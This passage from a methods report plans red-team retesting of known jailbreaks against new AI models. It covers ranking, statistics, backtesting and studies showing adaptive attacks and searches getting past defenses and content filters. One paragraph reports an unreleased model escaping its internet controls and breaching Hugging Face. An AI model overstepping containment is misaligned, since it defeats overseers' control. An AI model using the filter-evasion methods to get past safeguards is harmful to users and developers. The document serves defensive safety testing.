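The improvement was largest on the most resistant target, where the success rate rose fivefold. But even there, random combinations worked 9% of the time, so the bandit soon had hundreds of successes to learn from. If only one attempt in 1,000 worked, 10,000 random trials would produce about ten successes, so a bandit would have very little to learn from at first. Ten thousand trials would also be far too many for most agent tests.

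These trials used newly generated prompts, while a red team would choose stored prompts from its attack record. The bandit should still be useful, but it should start from the team's predictions instead of treating every group alike. For example, a group with a predicted success rate of 50% could start with a Beta(2, 2) distribution, and one with a predicted rate of 5% could start with Beta(1, 19). Strong predictions then determine the first few tests, and results on the new model gradually outweigh them.

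The team also has to decide what counts as a reward. If every success counts equally, the bandit will keep running versions of a template already known to work. Giving credit only for the first few successes in each group shifts its testing toward other weaknesses. Someone should read those first successes, because the bandit will also keep running attacks whose responses the judge wrongly counts as unsafe.

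Like probes chosen for their strength, attacks chosen by a bandit have a higher success rate than the new model's overall rate. A team that wants both numbers should set aside some tests for attacks chosen at random and estimate the overall rate from those alone.

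## A worked test plan for a new model

The numbers in this example are invented, but a real team could follow the same steps. In the example, a team is about to release a new model and has attack records for three earlier ones. Model A is its last release, model B is the release before that, and model C is an older model from another company. The team measured how similar each is to the new model and got 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. Dividing each figure by their total, 0.80, gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

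### Ranking six attack groups

To predict a group's success rate on the new model, the team multiplies the group's rate on each earlier model by that model's weight and adds the results. For group G1, this is 0.6 × 80% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 80%. The team then multiplies the prediction by a severity score from 1 to 10 for how much harm a successful attack could do.

| Group | Model A | Model B | Model C | Prediction | Severity | Score | Rank |
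|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 1 | 0.80 | 4 |
| G2 | 10% | 60% | 70% | 31% | 3 | 0.93 | 2 |
| G3 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 41% | 2 | 0.82 | 3 |
| G4 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 4% | 10 | 0.40 | 5 |
| G5 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 19% | 8 | 1.52 | 1 |
| G6 | 0% | 80% | 90% | 33% | 1 | 0.33 | 6 |

G1 is the most likely to work, but it ranks fourth because a successful attack would do little harm. G5 ranks first even though about four in five tries will probably fail.

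Setting G4's severity at 10 and G1's at 1 means the team would give up ten successes in G1 to find one in G4. If the testers wouldn't accept that trade, they should change the severities. G4 would need a severity of 21 to reach the top three.

The scores for G2, G3 and G1 are too close for their order to mean much. G2's score depends heavily on results from the older models, because its attacks rarely worked on model A. If the weights were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, G2 would drop from second to fourth.

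The order also depends on what the team wants from the tests. The score is the expected harm from a single try. A team that plans ten tries per group and needs only one success to show a weakness exists could instead use the chance of at least one success. For G4, that chance is 1 − 0.96^10, or 34%, which gives a score of 3.4 and moves the group to second place. The 34% estimate is probably too high because the formula assumes that every attack in the group has the same 4% chance.

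### Choosing the severities

In software testing, *Historical Value-Based Approach for Cost-cognizant Test Case Prioritization* notes that earlier methods required estimates of cost and severity without specifying how to make them, and proposes taking both from past records. An attack record can supply past severities, but a severity measured on an old model may be too low for a new one.

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, for example by forcing it to work in a code, so a tester might reasonably give complicated attacks a lower severity. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured this loss in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five biology benchmarks and compared the models' accuracy with and without each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score. Claude Opus 4.6, a much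 more capable model, lost 7.7% when using maximum reasoning.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks used codes, and the more capable models were better at decoding them. Suppose G4's attacks also encode the request. If the team reduced G4's severity by the loss measured on Haiku 4.5, the severity would fall from 10 to 6.7 and G4's score would be 0.27, putting it last, behind G6. With the loss measured on Opus 4.6, its severity would be 9.2 and it would stay in fifth place.

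The loss was larger for some tasks. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as a research agent, nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. That may overstate the loss from a well-designed attack, because Zhu and colleagues adapted the jailbreaks to agents in only one way. An automated attack that searches for text to get past safety filters lowered Opus 4.6's scores on the ordinary benchmarks by just 2%.

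The study covers one family of models, and harmless questions may not be a perfect substitute for harmful ones. Most of the jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so the results show how much harm an attack could do if it worked, not how likely it is to work. Even so, the team should base an attack's severity on what the new model can do without a jailbreak, and lower it only if tests of that attack on that model show a loss of capability. Zhu and colleagues similarly advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that the model is safe.

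### When some tests take longer

In the example so far, every group takes the same time to test. Suppose instead that G5 consists of attacks on agents and takes four days to test, while every other group takes one. Dividing each group's score by its number of days gives a new order.

| Group | Score | Days | Score per day | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| G3 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 2 |
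| G1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 3 |
| G4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 4 |
| G5 | 1.52 | 4 | 0.38 | 5 |
| G6 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 6 |

G5 falls from first to fifth. This order makes sense if the team might have to stop at any time, because it puts the most valuable days first. With a fixed deadline, it can leave days unused. If the team has seven days and goes down the list, it tests G2, G3, G1 and G4, finds that G5 no longer fits, and tests G6. The total score is 3.28, and two days are left over. Testing G5, G2, G3 and G1 takes all seven days and scores 4.07. Six groups have only 64 possible combinations, so a short program can compare them all.

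The cost should include checking the results as well as running the tests. A keyword judge can check thousands of responses for almost nothing, but an expert may need to read a response about biology. *TERMINATOR (2019)*, a study of the order in which to test user interfaces, describes a version of APFD that counts both kinds of cost and the severity of each fault. *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization* (Elbaum and Malishevsky, 2001) introduced this kind of measure.

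### Why the fourth group is random

Suppose all groups take the same amount of work and the team can test four of them, with ten tries each. The team tests the top three, G5, G2 and G3. It then picks the fourth at random from G1, G4 and G6, giving each a one in three chance.

If the team always tested only the top four, it would never learn whether the bottom of its list was wrong. G4 failed on both of the most similar models, so it will rank low again next time. Without new results, its prediction will stay low even if a change in training makes its attacks work again.

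The random choice lowers the total score by a modest 7% on average. Choosing G1, the next group on the list, would bring the total to 4.07. The three remaining groups have an average score of 0.51, so choosing one at random brings the total to 3.78 on average.

Testing one random group per release reveals little about the other two, but the results add up over several releases. If attacks from the randomly chosen groups succeed much more often than predicted, the team knows that its ranking is missing weaknesses. The team has to choose the group with a random number generator, because a tester who picks one that "looks interesting" brings back the judgment that the random choice is supposed to check. If switching between groups is easy, the team can learn more by spreading the ten tries over all three groups and picking the attacks within each at random.

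### Updating a prediction after ten tries

Suppose four of the ten tries in G5 succeed. The team predicted 19% and observed 40%, and the best estimate is somewhere in between. The team can combine the two figures with a Beta distribution, as it would for the survival rate of old attacks. Feng and colleagues use the general formula, in which k successes in n tries change the starting parameters α and β to α + k and β + n − k.

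The team first has to decide how many tries its prediction is worth. If it chooses ten, the starting parameters for G5 are 1.9 and 8.1, which have a mean of 19%. After the tests they are 5.9 and 14.1, so the new estimate is

5.9 / (5.9 + 14.1) = 29.5%.

If the assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 14% and 47%. Treating the prediction as worth five tries would have given an estimate of 33%, and treating it as worth 40 would have given 23%. The team can choose the number of tries by checking which would have given the best estimates for past releases.

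The new results must come from the same kind of test as the old ones. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks that used less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword judge, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that scored how harmful the responses were. If the team testing the new model had used a keyword judge on its earlier models and a stricter judge on the new one, the update would show an improvement that never happened.

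The estimate is also more reliable for the next few tries than for the next thousand. *Depth, Not Breadth (2026)* tried to extrapolate jailbreak results beyond 100 tries using a Beta distribution. Many requests had never been broken, so it added a separate share of requests with no chance of success. The fitted curve still didn't match the observed results at 100 tries, and the paper drew no conclusions about larger numbers.

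### What it means when every try fails

Suppose the team randomly chose G4 and all ten tries failed. The update formula lowers the estimate from 4% to 2%, but that figure is low almost entirely because of results on the earlier models. To judge the new tests by themselves, the team can calculate the highest success rate at which ten failures in a row would not be very surprising.

For a true rate p, setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

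p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten tries, the limit is 26%, so the tests can't rule out that G4, the group with the highest severity, works a quarter of the time. When the number of tries, n, is more than about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The team would need 74 failures in a row to bring the limit below the 4% success rate it predicted.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to public safety benchmarks. No successes in 520 tests gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the attack success rate, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. A rate below the limit can still matter. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 tests 59% of the time.

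The team should also ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. The regulator would need 915 tests without a failure to accept the lower rate. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it would need 9,204.

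The bound applies only to the set of attacks from which the team drew its tests at random. If all 40 tries had failed, the team couldn't use n = 40 in the formula to conclude that fewer than 7.5% of the attacks in its record work, because it chose 30 of the tries by rank and the other ten came from a single group. The bound also doesn't cover attacks missing from the record or measure how often the model will fail in actual use. Kaur points out that the inputs that cause failures could be very rare in a test set and very common among users.

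The tests must also be independent. If 520 prompts come from templates with 25 versions each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent tests (520 / (1 + 24 × 0.1)). This raises the limit from about 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur calls this correction an approximation. An adaptive attacker's whole campaign counts as one test, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

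Finding no successful attacks can also mean that the judge missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from finding none. If a judge catches only 80% of successful attacks, the upper limit on the success rate after n tests with no detected success is about 3 / (0.8 × n). For 300 tests, that is 1.25% instead of 1%.

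A developer can learn more from failed attacks by estimating how close each one came to working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the chance that each of several hundred prompts would produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. They used the ten highest chances to predict the chance for the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological requests were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million, but they can't rank groups with similar scores. The method assumes that the larger set contains the same kinds of prompts as the smaller one.

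### Testing the method on the last release

Before relying on this plan, the team should backtest it by treating model A as the new model and predicting its results using only data from before its release. This means leaving out attacks added to the record later. Attacks discovered on model A would be especially misleading, since they are in the record because they worked on that model.

The team also has to recalculate the similarity weights. Suppose model A's similarities to models B and C give weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

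| Group | Predicted for model A | Actual | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| G2 | 62.5% | 10% | 52.5 |
| G3 | 42.5% | 40% | 2.5 |
| G4 | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| G5 | 17.5% | 20% | 2.5 |
| G6 | 82.5% | 0% | 82.5 |

The average error is 25 points. The team would have had the same average error if it had assumed that model A would have the same results as model B, so the similarity weights didn't help. The ranking was only slightly better than picking groups at random. After multiplying by severity, the team would have tested G2, G5 and G4 first. These three groups account for 54% of the total severity-weighted success on model A, while three random groups would account for 50% on average.

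Nearly all the error comes from G2 and G6, which worked well on models B and C but rarely or never on model A. The developer may have trained model A to resist them. If the new model received the same training, the current predictions of 31% and 33% for these groups are probably too high. This gives the team a reason to test G1 before G2.

OpenAI has run a similar test, but to predict misbehavior in ordinary use rather than the success of attacks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave a new model the opening parts of real conversations with its predecessor and counted how often its replies were unacceptable. They finalized their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4 before looking at what happened after its release, though they had improved their method in the meantime.

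Williams and colleagues' predictions were better than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy matters more, their predictions were closer than assuming no change for 8. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues disclosed that they had copied one of the old rates incorrectly, and that fixing the mistake made their method look worse. A red team should keep a similar record of its predictions and corrections, because it is easy to adjust a method until it fits a release whose results are already known.

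### Checking the probabilities

Six groups are too few to show whether a team's probabilities are right, so the team needs separate predictions for many attacks. Suppose a larger backtest covers 200 attacks, and the team sorts them by predicted chance of success.

| Predicted chance | Attacks | Expected successes | Actual successes | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 2 | 2% |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 6 | 12% |
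| 40% | 30 | 12 | 9 | 30% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 15 | 75% |

In this calibration table, the first and last columns would roughly match if the predictions were well calibrated. The ranking is good, since the actual rate rises with every row, but the predicted probabilities are too high. Any one of these gaps could easily be due to chance, but the team expected 43 successes in total and got 32, which would be unusual if the attacks were independent and the probabilities were right. The team could multiply its next predictions by 32/43, or about 0.74, which would lower the expected number of successes without changing the order of the groups.

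The Brier score summarizes the quality of the predictions in one number. For each attack, the team subtracts the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) from the predicted probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. If an attack has a predicted 80% chance of success, its squared difference is 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

The team's predictions for the 200 attacks have a Brier score of 0.090. If the average success rate on earlier models was 25%, predicting 25% for every attack would have scored 0.143, so the team's predictions reduced the score by 37%. The comparison has to use a rate that the team knew before the release. If the plan includes a random choice, the team should also repeat the backtest with many different draws, as Asgari and colleagues did when they ran each selection method 30 times.

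The Brier score is less useful when successes are very rare. If an attack works, a prediction of 1% adds 0.980 to the total and a prediction of 0.01% adds 0.9998, which is almost the same even though the second prediction was much worse. Williams and colleagues instead used a logarithmic score, which adds −ln(p) when an event with predicted probability p happens, so the same two predictions add 4.6 and 9.2. A prediction of exactly zero would have an infinite penalty if the attack worked, so they added 0.5 to each count of successes and 1 to the number of trials. With this adjustment, no successes in ten tries becomes 0.5 / 11, or 4.5%.

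## How the predictions go wrong and how to notice

A calibration table shows that a team's predictions were wrong, but not why. The team should first rule out chance. It should also score the old and new responses with the same judge, in case a change of judge caused the error. Most remaining errors have one of six causes, each with a different remedy.

### The developer has trained on the known attacks

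A model trained on stored attack prompts may learn to refuse those prompts without learning to refuse others like them. The stored attacks then fail, and the model looks safer than it is.

Predictions go wrong when they rely on static tests, which send fixed prompts, rather than on adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed prompts or weak automated attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

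Three of the 12 defenses train the model on examples of attacks. One, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections but 96% of attacks from an adaptive search. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed on every harmful request in the test. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize to new ones.

These attackers had large computing budgets, and the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to break each defense, so the 90% figure is not a forecast of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The results do show that a model can resist nearly every stored attack and still fail against a determined attacker. Because the attacks were new, they are not direct evidence that rewording an old prompt would have worked.

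Three other defenses, which add instructions to the prompt, did not change which types of attack worked. A record of attack strategies may therefore stay useful after the stored texts have stopped working.

Testers can detect this problem by running stored prompts alongside fresh ones that use the same strategy. If none of 20 stored prompts work on the new model but 8 of 20 fresh ones do, the gap is unlikely to be chance, which would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. Testers kept the stored prompts because they worked on the old model, so the stored prompts should do better than the fresh ones there. If the order reverses on the new model, the developer has probably trained on the stored prompts.

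The team should then base its prediction for that group on the new prompts. It should also withhold some attacks from the people who train the model, so that later tests include prompts the model was not trained on. When testers report an attack and retest it later, as He and Li did with GPT-5.6 Sol, they should retest reworded versions too.

### A filter blocks what the model would still obey

Many companies put separate filters around a model to check prompts, responses or both. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten jailbreak methods on seven models and measured how many attempts six filters would have caught. Nearly every method was detectable by at least one filter.

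TAP, for example, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against the small model Mistral-7B when no filter was in place. The table shows how four of the filters performed against the same attempts. The last column comes from a separate test on harmless requests.

| Filter | TAP attempts that passed | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 8% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 28% | 5% |
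| OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter | 1% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% |

With Llama Guard in place, TAP could succeed at most 8% of the time. A team that predicted 98% from tests without a filter would be right about the model but badly wrong about the product. PromptGuard's low figure means little because the filter also flagged every harmless request. The harmless requests, such as those about the history of bomb technology, covered the same subjects as the harmful ones, so all four filters would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

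Xin and colleagues mostly used attacks that weren't designed to get past filters. When Nasr and colleagues gave an adaptive attacker the filter's score after each attempt, the attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four filters, including PromptGuard, and 71% of the time against the fourth. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an automated search got 92% to 100% of harmful prompts past Anthropic's biology filter, which stopped most of their other jailbreaks almost every time. If a known attack fails only because of a filter, an attacker may need to change only the part that the filter detects.

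A developer can confirm the cause by repeating the attack with the filters off. It can then predict each stage separately:

P(success) = P(prompt passes) × P(model complies) × P(response passes).

If the three chances are 30%, 50% and 40%, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. If a new output filter lets through 80% of the harmful responses instead of 40%, the rate doubles to 12%, although the model hasn't changed. The second and third chances must be measured only on attempts that got through the earlier stages. Xin and colleagues found that the attacks that succeeded on the most resistant models also tended to be harder for filters to detect, so multiplying the overall rates could give the wrong answer.

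### A more capable model can follow the attack

Some attacks fail because the model lacks a skill they require. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which the model must communicate in a code. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced only gibberish, but newer models, including Gemini 3 and versions of GPT-5, could use the code, and the attack worked on them.

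The paper's working hypothesis is that a task can be hard enough that safety training fails but easy enough that the model can still help. If so, the weakness may be temporary, because a model that finds the code easy might recognize the harmful request and refuse again. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that greater capability always makes such attacks more successful.

In Zhu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and in a check of transcripts from three models, successful decoding correlated with correct answers (0.79). Most of the improvement on attacks without ciphers came between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up, Sonnet 4, while improvement on complex ciphers continued more gradually up to the most capable model. An attack's past failures are therefore least reliable as evidence when the attack is complicated.

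Testers can check for this problem before sending any harmful requests by putting harmless questions into the same code or format and comparing the old and new models' answers. If only the new model answers correctly, they should treat the attack's failures on the old model as missing results and test the attack early on the new one.

### The model runs in a different state from the one tested

A prediction may hold for the configuration in the attack record but fail for the one customers use. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues measured how much an ordinary system prompt can change the success of a fixed attack. Their term "operational state" means the condition that earlier context, such as a system prompt, creates in a model.

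The researchers tested seven open models with three automated attacks: PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA. They used each attack to generate prompts for 50 harmful requests against each model in its default state. They then sent the same prompts to the model in that state and in five others, each created by a system prompt describing one personality trait, such as conscientiousness or agreeableness. The temperature was 0, and GPT-4 judged the responses. Without a jailbreak, none of the harmful requests succeeded in any state.

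The largest increase was for LAA on the smaller Llama 2 model, where the conscientiousness prompt raised the success rate from 2% to 58%. The same system prompt raised PAIR's success on that model by only 4 percentage points and left AutoDAN's unchanged. Some decreases were almost as large, such as AutoDAN's drop from 54% to 2% on Llama 3.1 in one state.

Park and colleagues emphasize that at least one personality prompt gave a higher success rate than the default in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone could produce it. If the default were no different from the five personality prompts, it would have the highest rate in only about one combination in six, so at least one prompt would beat it in about 17 or 18 of the 21. The size of the changes is much better evidence. In one case the rate rose from 2% to 58%, which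 means that 28 more requests out of 50 succeeded.

They also propose measuring stability as 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the success rates across the six states. A value of 1 means that the rate is the same in all six states. These are some of the results for LAA.

| Model | Default state | Five other states | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 10–58% | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 6–38% | 0.80 |
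| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 72–84% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38–86% | 0.62 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94–98% | 0.98 |

The two Llama 3 models look almost equally weak by default, but a prediction from the default state would be much less reliable for Llama 3.1. Vicuna has the highest stability score in the table because the attack nearly always works on it, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe.

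Ordinary role prompts had large effects too. Park and colleagues tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online, in a setting where the default success rate was 14%. A prompt that made the model a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, while one that made it a performance engineer lowered it by 10. A prompt's wording also mattered. The original agreeableness prompt lowered LAA's success rate on the larger Llama 2 model from 14% to 6%, but the rate averaged 18% across ten paraphrases of that prompt. A team can't safely classify a system prompt as protective after testing only one wording.

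All seven models are small and fairly old, so these figures may not apply to current commercial models. The results do agree with the wide range that Helm and colleagues found across 100 system prompts for Gemma 3 4B. A team whose errors cluster in certain configurations should stop using one probability for all configurations. It can run a few strong attacks from different groups under each common system prompt, then fully test the configurations that look weakest.

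Developers may be able to find those configurations without generating responses. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one model's internal activity just before it answered. Across the six states, the average classifier score correlated closely with the attack success rate (r = 0.94). For the users' role prompts, which weren't in the training data, the correlation was 0.61. The experiment covered only one model and one attack, so a team would have to check that the method works on its own model.

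### Nobody tests the attacks predicted to fail

The test plan included a random choice of attacks because a team that tests only the top of its list never corrects low predictions that are wrong. Machine learning researchers call this problem selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, connects it to verification bias in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong because only some patients get the definitive test.

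In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues showed how small differences can grow when predictions decide where people look. They modeled software that sends police to areas in proportion to the crime already recorded there. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, and B currently gets 90% of the visits. B's expected share of newly recorded crimes is

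(0.9 × 0.11) / (0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 90.8%.

B's share of visits therefore keeps rising slightly until B gets all of them. It should get 52%, in proportion to actual crime. In a simulation based on data from Oakland, California, one area ended up with every visit when it should have had 57%. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it.

A red team that ranks attack groups by the number of successes found can make the same mistake, because groups with more tests produce more successes. Dividing by the number of tries prevents this, but groups that nobody tests still produce no new results. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model retrained only on observed outcomes can end up as far as possible from the best one, even if the world doesn't change. In the paper's example, the model never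 gets outcomes for 90% of cases.

A team should compare the results of its randomly chosen attacks with the predictions and record how many releases have passed since it last tested each group.

Ensign and colleagues correct the bias by giving each discovery less weight the more likely someone was to look there. Suppose a team has 200 attacks, tests the top 30, and adds 10 chosen at random from the other 170. Twelve of the top attacks work, and so does one of the random ones. Each random attack stands for 17, so the estimated total is 12 + 17 = 29 out of 200 (14.5%). Counting all 40 tests equally would give 13 out of 40 (32.5%). The corrected estimate is still rough, because with only one success in ten random tests, the number of working attacks among the 170 could be anywhere from one to about 70.

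Valdrighi and colleagues instead give each unobserved case a range of plausible outcomes and train the model for the worst of them. In a simulated lending system, this worked almost as well as having data on every outcome. A red team could also plan with the top of a range. For a group that failed all of its last ten tries, the team would use the 26% upper limit instead of the best estimate of 2%. The range should widen with each release for which the group isn't tested. Once the range could contain almost any success rate, the team needs to test the group again.

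### The mix of attacks changes

Attackers adopt new methods, so a prediction can be accurate for recorded attacks while missing more and more of those in use. The best evidence comes from detectors, classifiers built to recognize jailbreak prompts. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

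Retraining the detector every week solved most of the problem, even when it learned from its own labels instead of new human ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the fixed detector. Retraining on human labels did no better. But learning from its own labels worked this well only because the change was gradual and the detector started with enough labeled data. In tests by Piet and colleagues at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, this detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when it started with one week of human labels and 0.2% when it started with a month.

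It also did badly on types of attack that weren't in the data, catching only 10% of successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of successful prompts with optimized suffixes. A second method caught 51% and 79%, respectively. It looks for prompts that produced a harmful response, separates the jailbreak from the request, and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the jailbreak produces several kinds of harm, the method flags it. A developer could use this method to find new attacks in real traffic and add them to its attack record.

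The data is old, and part of the change in it is simulated. The researchers drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 templates on a public website and estimated each template's use from its votes. The experiment also measured whether a detector recognizes new attacks, not whether old attacks work on new models. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat an old record as a sample of current attacks.

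A team can check its record of known attacks against new reports from users and outside testers. If 90% of new attacks fit an existing group at one release and only 60% do at the next, the record is becoming outdated. The team should add the new attacks and score its predictions for recent and older attacks separately.

Older, simple attacks should stay in the tests. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary conversations. Users kept attempting jailbreaks at about the same rate, even as newer models gave fewer harmful answers. These findings describe typical users, but a few skilled attackers could behave very differently.

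### Does retesting old attacks take effort away from finding new ones?

Critics could accept all these remedies and still argue that predicting which known attacks will succeed is a mistake. They have good grounds. Nasr and colleagues write that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. On a selected set of tests, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively broke every case. If skilled people find what automated tests miss, working on old attacks takes time they could spend finding new ones. A good result on old attacks may also make a team less willing to look for new ones.

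Ranking old attacks can make retesting cheaper, but it gives a red team's experts more time to search for new attacks only if they were running or checking the old tests. Facebook's test selection system let teams skip most of their software tests and miss very little, but what it saved was computing. If an automated rerun costs a few dollars, building a better ranking could take more of the experts' time than it saves.

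An invented example shows when each side is right. A team has 100 expert hours and finds a new weakness for every 15 hours it spends searching. Retesting every old attack takes 40 hours. Ranking the attacks and retesting only the most promising takes 20 hours and finds 90% of the old weaknesses that remain. The table gives the expected number of weaknesses found, assuming that all weaknesses are equally serious and that the search for new ones doesn't turn up old ones.

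| Plan | If 10 old weaknesses remain | If 1 remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retest everything, then search | 14.0 | 5.0 |
| Rank, retest some, then search | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Only search for new attacks | 6.7 | 6.7 |

With these numbers, ranking is worthwhile if at least two old weaknesses remain. The objection is therefore strongest for a developer that has fixed nearly every weakness in its record. Even then, a small retest can show whether the fixes still hold, and experts can start from the strategies that worked before.

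A controlled comparison would be the best way to settle the question. A developer could randomly assign equally skilled testers to two groups, give both the same new model and total budget, and let only one group use the ranked record. The budget would have to include the time spent building the ranking. The developer would compare the number and severity of the distinct weaknesses each group found, and repeat the experiment over several releases. Without such an experiment, a team can still examine the jailbreaks that outsiders find after each release. If most were already in the record and the team had skipped them, it should retest more. If most were new, it should move more of its experts' time to searching.

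## What a prediction can justify in a release decision

A team can use a prediction to decide which attacks to test first or which to skip. If the team still runs every test before release, a bad order only wastes time, but if it skips an attack that works, the company may release a vulnerable model without knowing it. The same can happen with a bad order if the deadline arrives before the team finishes its list.

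In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. A red team that skips tests because of a forecast takes the same kind of risk, although OpenAI misjudged the model's abilities rather than its resistance to known attacks.

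Low probabilities also add up. Suppose a team skips 500 attacks, each with a predicted 1% chance of working. If the predictions are right and the outcomes are independent, about five of the attacks will work, and the chance that none does is less than 1%. For a 95% chance that none works, each attack's probability would have to be about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 30,000 tests without a success, far more than the 500 tests the team skipped.

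The team can compare the price of a test with the harm it might prevent. If an agent test costs $50 and the attack has a 1% chance of working, skipping the test makes sense only if a working attack would do less than $5,000 of harm ($50 / 0.01). The harm may be that small for an attack that makes a chatbot swear, but not for one that gets help with a biological weapon, so a team should run every attack of that severity, whatever the forecast.

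### Lighter and fuller evaluations in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

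Companies can comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires them to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Jailbreaks matter because the safeguards against these risks have to withstand attacks.

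The chapter has two levels of evaluation, one lighter and one fuller. Companies run the lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose, which might be a date, an amount of training or a wider group of users. These evaluations don't have to meet the chapter's standards for scientific rigor, but a worrying result can lead to a fuller assessment. Ten probe prompts or a short run of the strongest known attacks would fit well at the lighter level.

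At a minimum, a company must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. The chapter suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, so the order of tests still matters.

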